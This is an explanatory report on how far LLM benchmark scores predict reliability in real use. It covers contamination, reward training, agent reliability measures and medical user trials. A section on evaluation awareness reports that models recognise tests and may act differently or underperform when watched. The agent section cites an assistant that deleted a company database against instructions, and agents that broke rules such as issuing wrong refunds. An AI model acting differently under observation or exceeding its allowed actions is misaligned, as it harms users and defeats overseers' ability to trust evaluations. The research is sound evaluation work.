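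This dose may still be too high. It rests on an estimate that any given MBPP problem has four duplicates per 10,000 training examples. If each of those examples duplicated only one of MBPP's roughly 420 problems, duplicates would make up about 17% of the training data. Many examples therefore probably duplicate several problems, whereas in the experiment each MuSR question had four duplicates of its own.

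### Rewards for wrong answers

A contaminated model may not use what it has memorised until later training makes it do so. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training makes the rewarded replies more likely. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, so the model could not have learned from them which steps were correct.

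In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the model had already memorised many of the test problems, and that the training made it more likely to retrieve the answers. They gave models the beginning of a problem and asked them to complete and solve it. Two Qwen models showed signs of having memorised MATH-500, a set of competition problems, while a Llama and an OLMo model did not. On LiveMathBench, which the researchers treat as free of contamination, Qwen2.5-Math improved only slightly. They suggest that this gain came from setting out solutions in the expected format.

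They also measured perplexity, which indicates how unexpected a text is to a model. If pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t of a text with T tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ).

Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. As Qwen was trained with rewards for wrong answers, its perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of problem and answer. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. Better reasoning doesn't easily explain why Qwen gave the right answers higher probability while getting worse at predicting the problems.

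Yan and colleagues copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original one to locate the memorised answers. The original model then often gave the trained model's right answers, especially when the activity came from components thought to store facts. The same procedure had little effect in Llama.

These internal experiments may have included questions the model had not memorised. The researchers treated a question as memorised if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, but a model that solves a problem half the time will show this pattern by chance on a quarter of such problems, even without training. A more direct test would be to edit problems so that their correct answers change. If the training brings out memorised answers, the model should give the old answers to the edited problems more often than it did before the training.

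### Training against misleading text

Developers can also train for robustness directly. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model in two roles. In the first, the model edits a short passage of a correct partial solution to introduce a mistake, and it earns a reward if the final answer is wrong. In the second, it continues from the edited solution and earns a reward if it still reaches the right answer. As the model gets better at recovering, it has to introduce more effective mistakes to earn the first reward.

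At first the model almost never recovered from the mistake, so it had few successes to learn from. With a 0.1% chance of recovery, for example, 64 attempts would include a success only 6% of the time. The researchers therefore showed the model the correct and mistaken passages side by side and had it write a short correction. They then trained it to produce that correction after seeing only the mistake.

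All the training used mistakes inserted into solutions, but the tests included other tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, unedited | 84.9 | 93.7 |
| GSM8K, with a mistake by GPT-5 in the partial solution | 7.2 | 85.7 |
| GSM8K, with the question itself edited | 53.6 | 89.8 |
| Finding and explaining the first error in a finished solution | 16.2 | 72.7 |

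The mistakes by GPT-5 are new, but of the same kind as those in training. The edited questions are the more useful test, because the training did not change the questions. Accuracy rose by 36 points on the edited questions and by 9 on unedited problems, so the benefit apparently extended to a new kind of edit.

The size of this gain is uncertain. Before training, another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, reportedly scored 25.6% on edited versions of problems it reliably solved and 39.2% on edited versions of all the problems. It should have done better on the problems it could reliably solve, so one of these figures may be wrong. Training also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If the tests had the same limit, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish in time. The researchers also didn't compare the method with an equal amount of ordinary training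 on unedited problems.

*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method, which adds misleading hints to questions and trains the model to solve them anyway. It trained Qwen3-4B this way and tested it on several other kinds of edit. Accuracy rose from 73.9% to 79.1% on the hard versions in *MATH-Perturb*, where the original problem's solution method no longer works. Distractors in MMLU exam questions lowered accuracy by 9.4 points before training and 4.9 after it. But irrelevant information in arithmetic problems lowered accuracy by about as much after training (3.1 points) as before it (3.0 points).

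The trained model also improved on unedited problems. Its score on the 2026 AIME, held after the original model's training data ended, rose from 56.8% to 70.8%. The gain on *MATH-Perturb* may therefore reflect a general improvement in mathematics. A model given ordinary reinforcement learning with the same training budget scored 62.2% on that exam, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison on edited questions.

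### A test that separates the explanations

Suppose a developer trains a model on published problems with distractor clauses, such as the remark that Mara's bags are green. To find out what the model learned, a tester could give it four groups of questions before and after the training:

1. The published problems.
2. New problems with the same kind of distractor, such as the colour of a crate.
3. New problems with other kinds of edit. Some should contain an added sentence that does matter, such as "Three of the pears are rotten, and Mara throws them away", which changes the answer from 24 to 21.
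4. New problems without any edit.

A model that has learned to ignore every added sentence would do well on the second group but would still answer 24 when Mara throws pears away.

| Published problems | New problems, same edit | New kinds of edit | Unedited problems | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Same | Same | Same | The model memorised the published problems |
| Better | Better | Same | Same | It learned to handle this kind of edit |
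| Better | Better | Worse | Same | It learned a rule that is wrong elsewhere, such as ignoring added sentences |
| Better | Better | Better | Same | It relies less on the spurious cue |
| Better | Better | Better | Better by a similar amount | It improved at the task generally |

The last two rows differ only in the unedited problems. The tester can subtract the general improvement to estimate the gain in robustness:

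gain = (edited after − edited before) − (unedited after − unedited before).

For Qwen3-8B, the figures on edited questions give (89.8 − 53.6) − (93.7 − 84.9) = 27.4 points. The subtraction is less reliable when accuracy on unedited problems is close to 100% and has little room to rise. Comparing the model with a second copy given the same amount of ordinary training would show how much of the gain comes from the special training.

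The test also needs enough questions. With 500 separate questions for each of the four scores in the formula and accuracy around 80%, the gain has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so an estimated gain of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

Outsiders usually cannot test a commercial model before and after a particular part of its training. They can compare its scores on published problems and new ones, but the new problems may be easier or harder. An older model, trained before the test was published, can help check whether the two sets are equally difficult. If it does equally well on both while a newer model does much better on the published set, contamination is a likely reason.

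A tester who only writes new problems cannot distinguish the second row of the table from the fourth. The clauses in the 2026 GSM-NoOp replication, for example, were new but were written using the published examples as a guide. A platform such as Dynabench can continually supply new questions, but if its writers repeat the same kinds of edit, a model can learn those too. The tester therefore has to keep some kinds of edit out of published examples, as well as keeping individual questions private.

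## How far test results predict reliability in use

A test measures how often a model fails on the inputs in the test. To predict how often it will fail in actual work, a tester also needs to know how common each kind of input is there. If pᵢ is the share of inputs of kind i, and fᵢ is the model's failure rate on that kind, the overall failure rate is

F = Σ pᵢ × fᵢ.

Suppose a model fails on 1% of ordinary inputs and on 40% of inputs that resemble the edited questions in a test.

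| Share of inputs that resemble the edited ones | Overall failure rate | Share of all failures that occur on them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.04% | 4% |
| 5% | 2.95% | 68% |
| 100% | 40% | 100% |

The test result is the same in every row. In the first row, a developer would gain more by working on ordinary errors. The two kinds of failure become equally common when about 2.4% of inputs resemble the edited ones.

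The last row applies when somebody can choose the input, for example to get a false claim past an automatic checker. The risk is higher still if that person can keep trying.

The formula counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as one failure each. Multiplying each term by the average harm from a failure on that kind of input gives the expected harm instead, and a rare kind of input can then account for most of the total.

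Studies of edited questions estimate fᵢ for the edits they use, but most don't estimate pᵢ. Their estimates of fᵢ may not hold in use either, because users' variations can be milder or harsher than the testers'.

### What 300 successes show

If a model fails on a share f of inputs, the chance that it gets through n independent inputs without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for f gives approximately

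f = 3 / n.

Under the statistical rule of three, a model that succeeds on all of 300 random inputs probably has a failure rate below 1%, in the sense that a model with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of doing so. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 successes in a row.

The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. In the first row of the table, 300 random inputs would include none of the difficult kind 74% of the time, so a tester would learn almost nothing from a perfect run about the 40% failure rate on those inputs. A tester who cares about them has to sample them separately and use the formula to combine the results.

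Asking 30 questions ten times each does not count as testing 300 inputs, and 50 variants of one problem do not count as 50 problems. If a judge model misses half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparent successes rises from 1% to 2%.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of repeated success on easy questions, which might seem close to what users need. Google DeepMind released the test in November 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts, some with images and some with text alone, form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic.

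The researchers wrote new seed questions and kept those that met three requirements:

1. The question tests a single skill.
2. At least one of five models (two versions of Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) got it wrong at least once in four attempts.
3. Reviewers judged it easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that at least three of four human raters also had to answer each seed in the final set correctly. Models attempted every prompt six times, without web search or code.

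The main measure, family pass^4, requires four right answers to each of the four prompts, or 16 in all. The top five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first at 92.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon ranked fifth at 80.5%. All five scored 100% on family pass@4, which needs only one success in four attempts. The gap between the two family measures ranged from 7.6 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for the weakest model.

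A fall from about 97% to 86% looks large, but independent errors would have caused a much larger one. If a model had the same chance of success on every attempt, its expected family pass^4 would be

0.96¹⁶ ≈ 52%

0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, getting about 72 of 3,264 answers wrong. If those errors had been scattered at random, it would have answered everything correctly in about 70% of the families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, about 8% of the total.

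This concentration of errors helps users who know where the weak spots are, but it makes asking again less useful. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for another 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less on visual questions than on text.

The researchers selected seeds that had caused an error, so the scores, like those from other test sets built from failures, don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. The five models used for selection did not include the newest ones, which reduces the bias against the newest models but may not remove it for those from the same companies as those five.

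Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes the prompts as "straightforward, everyday questions". They are everyday in that anybody can understand them, but another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which few users are likely to need. The test gives values of fᵢ for 20 kinds of simple task, but somebody would still have to find out how often each occurs in use.

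The human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at these questions, below all five leading models. If errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's errors probably cluster too, so the true figure is likely higher. The sample of families is also small, so the 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is about 87% to 96%.

### Measures of agent reliability

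An agent that issues refunds or edits files can fail in ways other than giving a wrong answer. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite Replit's programming assistant, which deleted a company's working database despite instructions not to. They borrowed four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and divided them into twelve measures.

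| Property | How they tested it | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task | Low for all models, even on tasks they could solve |
| Robustness | Paraphrased instructions, tool faults and changed data formats | Faults and formats did little harm, while the effect of paraphrases varied widely |
| Predictability | Each agent's stated confidence, compared with its results | Newer models judged their overall success rate better, but not always which tasks they had failed |
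| Safety | A judge model's record of broken rules and their severity | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, where agents deal with airline customers. They left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. These faulty tasks had made agents look overconfident, because agents lost marks for correct solutions they were rightly sure of.

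Their measure of consistency in results is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. It is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or never solves and 0 for one that it solves half the time. Two agents can each succeed in 80% of runs and have very different scores. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 1. One with an 80% chance on every task would score 0.36 over a very large number of runs.

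An agent that fails everything also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but this may be partly because they failed the same tasks every time. With only five runs per task, an erratic agent also looks more consistent than it is. For a task with a true success rate of 50%, the expected score over five runs is 0.2, although the true score is 0.

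Predictability depends on whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate, which is called calibration, and on whether its confidence distinguishes successes from failures. An agent that reports 90% confidence after every task and succeeds in 90% of them is well calibrated, but the user can't tell which tenth of the work to check. An agent that was 99% confident after most successes and 40% confident after most failures would save far more checking. On GAIA, agents' ability to distinguish successes from failures did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the most recent models.

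Rabanser and colleagues conclude that rapid gains in accuracy over 24 months brought only small gains in reliability, with hardly any on GAIA. This may be partly because their overall score includes robustness to faults and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum and had little room to improve. The findings of low consistency and sensitivity to paraphrase do not have this problem, so they are better evidence.

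The researchers keep safety out of the overall score because an average can conceal a rare disaster. Their separate safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where severity runs from 0.25 for a minor violation to 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A bank would not treat the two as equal, so it would need the underlying counts.

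How much reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. An agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks may be useful to a programmer who reviews every change, but unacceptable for issuing refunds that no one checks. The two benchmarks also cannot establish that agents with better scores cause fewer incidents after release. That would require tracking the same agents in use.

### Artificial and natural changes

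Image recognition researchers have studied the gap between test results and reliability in use for longer. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, blur or small adversarial changes to the pixels. Others were natural, such as newly collected photographs or successive video frames.

A better classifier usually does better on changed images too, which says nothing about robustness in particular. Taori and colleagues therefore calculated

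effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − accuracy expected from the score on standard images.

Effective robustness is how far a classifier's accuracy on new photographs exceeds what its accuracy on standard images would predict. If classifiers that score 90% on standard images typically score 80% on new photographs, one that scores 90% on the first and 84% on the second has an effective robustness of 4 percentage points. Robustness to artificial changes, such as blur, mostly failed to carry over to natural ones. A classifier trained to cope with blur did better on blurred images, but was usually no more accurate on new photographs than its accuracy on standard images would predict. Training on much larger and more varied collections of images helped somewhat.

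In 2021, Miller and colleagues found that accuracy on standard images often predicted accuracy on naturally changed ones very closely. Across many models and several datasets, the two scores fell almost on a straight line after a simple rescaling. In those cases, models that scored higher on the standard test generally also scored higher under the new conditions. The relationship was much weaker for some artificial corruptions and for images of tissue from different hospitals, so it does not always hold.

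A test can rank models correctly and still greatly underestimate how often they will fail in use. If three models score 95%, 93% and 90% on a test and 75%, 70% and 62% in use, the ranking is the same, but the best model fails five times as often in use as on the test. The ranking may be enough for choosing between models, but deciding whether to use one at all requires the failure rate in use.

These results come from image classifiers, and language models may behave differently. But the results suggest a way to check tests of reasoning. A tester could take several models that do equally well on ordinary arithmetic problems and see whether the ones that do best when irrelevant clauses are added also do best on the messy problems users send. If they don't, the artificial test measures a real skill, but one that has little bearing on how well models handle users' problems.

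### Trials with actual users

People who use a model also decide what to tell it and whether to follow its advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, and was asked to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the medical conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

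They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants with a model were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Control participants' odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

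The transcripts indicate that information was lost in both directions between users and models. During the conversations, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, compared with about 95% when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user often did not include it in the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to choose from suggestions that were mostly wrong.

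The models also responded inconsistently. Two people sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. This effect of rewording arose in conversation, without a tester editing the messages.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether the models' scores on 236 MedQA exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios would have predicted these results. The scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did, and scores above 80% sometimes corresponded to success rates below 20% among participants. Noise may explain some of the missing correlation, because there were only 6 questions about tinnitus and 10 about brain bleeds, and a score of 80% on 6 questions has a standard error of about 16 points. But it does not explain why the exam scores were so much higher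 than the participants' success rates.

In another comparison, GPT-4o played the patient. These simulated users did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right action 57.3% of the time. They also varied far less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did.

The researchers report that simulated scores only weakly predicted real users' choices of action, with regression slopes between 0.20 and 0.33. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between scenarios in the simulation went with a 10-point difference among real users. A simulation can rank scenarios correctly and still have a low slope. For example, if real users scored 20% on the hard scenarios and 60% on the easy ones, and simulated users scored 0% and 100%, the slope would be 0.4. But for naming conditions,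 the slopes were close to zero or negative, so the simulation had no apparent value as a guide. These results are a reason for caution about the tests in which a language model plays a difficult patient, though those tests were designed to answer a different question.

The participants acted out a written scenario and were not ill themselves. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and a newer model might ask better questions or give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues say it is uncertain whether models with better exam scores will help actual users more. With only three models, the study also can't show how well exam scores rank models by their usefulness to such users. Its strongest result is that a model's success when given a complete description may greatly overstate how well people do with its help.

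### Models that recognise a test

Test results predict reliability in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing 12 models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. After each record, the model answered up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. Its score for that conversation was the share of answers that indicated a test.

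The researchers summarised the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models from the same company did better than older ones.

Some of this may come from a spurious cue in the collection. Ordinary chats made up 76% of the test conversations but only 56% of the real ones, and the rest showed agents at work. A model that labelled every chat a test and all agent work real would score about 0.60. The models scored much higher, so they must have used other information, but comparing chats only with chats and agent work only with agent work would remove this cue.

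The study also found that the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every model rated the real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Researchers who mix conversations from several models could mistake a model's recognition of a writing style for recognition of a test.

The experiment asked models directly whether they were looking at a test, but did not measure whether they consider this unprompted or act differently as a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews research on that question and finds mixed evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that when open-weight reasoning models wrote about being tested, it had little effect on their behaviour in benchmarks. Aranguri and Bloom found that such reasoning made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in a safety test. In 2025, Schoen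 and colleagues reported that it reduced how often models took covert actions against instructions.

*Value Leakage* (2026) measures how far a model's own values bias its answers without the model saying so. In one experiment, researchers began each prompt with a note that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour, and the bias fell greatly in almost all models. This is good evidence that such a note can change a test result. It is weaker evidence about models that work out for themselves that they are being tested, because the note may also have acted as an instruction to be careful. Comparing it with a note that asks for care but doesn't mention a test would separate the two effects.

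*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes measuring the problem directly. The tester gives a model the same task in a form that it recognises as a test and in a form that looks like normal use, and compares its behaviour. In symbols,

D = m(recognised as a test) − m(looks like normal use),

where m is the behaviour of interest, such as the rate of correct answers. If D is large, the test result should not support a claim about normal use. The tester also has to confirm that the second form really does pass for normal use, and the recognition scores above suggest that this is getting harder.

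A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts results less when the cause of that suspicion is also present in use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings, such as an artificial-looking set of files. If users send the same strange task, the model will be just as suspicious of them, and the test is still a fair sample of use. If an artificial file name appears only in tests, the suspicion it causes will be absent in use, so the results may not carry over.

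Most of this evidence concerns safety and honesty, not arithmetic or diagnosis. A model has less incentive to underperform deliberately on an arithmetic problem, but the form of the question could still affect its answer. If it treats the problem as a trick question, it may check for irrelevant clauses more carefully than it would in a customer's email, and its test score would then overstate its reliability in use. A tester could check for this by putting the same calculation in an exam-style problem and in an ordinary invoice, then comparing the model's accuracy on each.

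### Data that would link tests to use

Logs of actual use are the most direct source for pᵢ. A company could classify many requests automatically to estimate how common each kind is, then have people grade a random sample of each kind to estimate fᵢ. Each kind needs its own sample because 2,000 requests chosen at random would include only about two of a kind that makes up 0.1% of use. User privacy limits who can do this, and outside researchers often depend on what a company chooses to share.

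Logs are also biased, because people stop giving a model work that it does badly. The log of a weak model may therefore contain mostly work it can handle. People then bring harder requests to a better model, and its overall failure rate can rise even though it has improved on every kind of task. Keeping pᵢ and fᵢ separate makes this effect visible.

Some benchmarks draw on real use. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, whose creators used more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents to build tests with emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs. About 10% of attempts that reached a generally correct result still broke at least one safety requirement.

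The ranking depended on the software environment, which controls a model's access to data and tools. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment called Pi and worse in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular environment, and a company that uses a different environment has to repeat the test. Tasks based on real logs predict the overall failure rate only if the mix of tasks matches the user's own work.

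Incident records can capture rare failures that random samples miss, because a sample of a few thousand requests will probably not include a one-in-a-million disaster. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that developers report and analyse incidents as other safety-critical industries do. These records cannot give a failure rate on their own, because some failures may go unreported. Twenty reported failures in a million jobs would mean 100 actual failures if users report one in five, but 1,000 if they report one in fifty. Developers could estimate how many failures go unreported by following up on a random sample of jobs.

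Neither kind of record shows whether a test could have predicted the failures, because testers can easily find a test afterwards that appears to explain them. They can avoid this by registering predictions before deployment. Bean and colleagues registered the design and analysis of their trial with users in advance, though they added the tests of models alone later. A registered prediction would also state the expected failure rate, for each kind of input and overall.

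In the example at the start, a tester who expects 5% of inputs to be of the difficult kind would predict a failure rate of 2.95%. In a random sample of 2,000 jobs, that is 59 failures, and chance would usually keep the count between about 44 and 74. Suppose people check the jobs and find 100 failures. If 200 of the jobs were difficult and 82 of those failed, the failure rate on difficult jobs was 41%, almost exactly as predicted. The test was accurate, but difficult jobs were twice as common as the tester had assumed. If only 100 jobs were difficult and 81 of those failed, the tester had assumed the right mix, but the model failed far more often on real difficult jobs than it had in the test.
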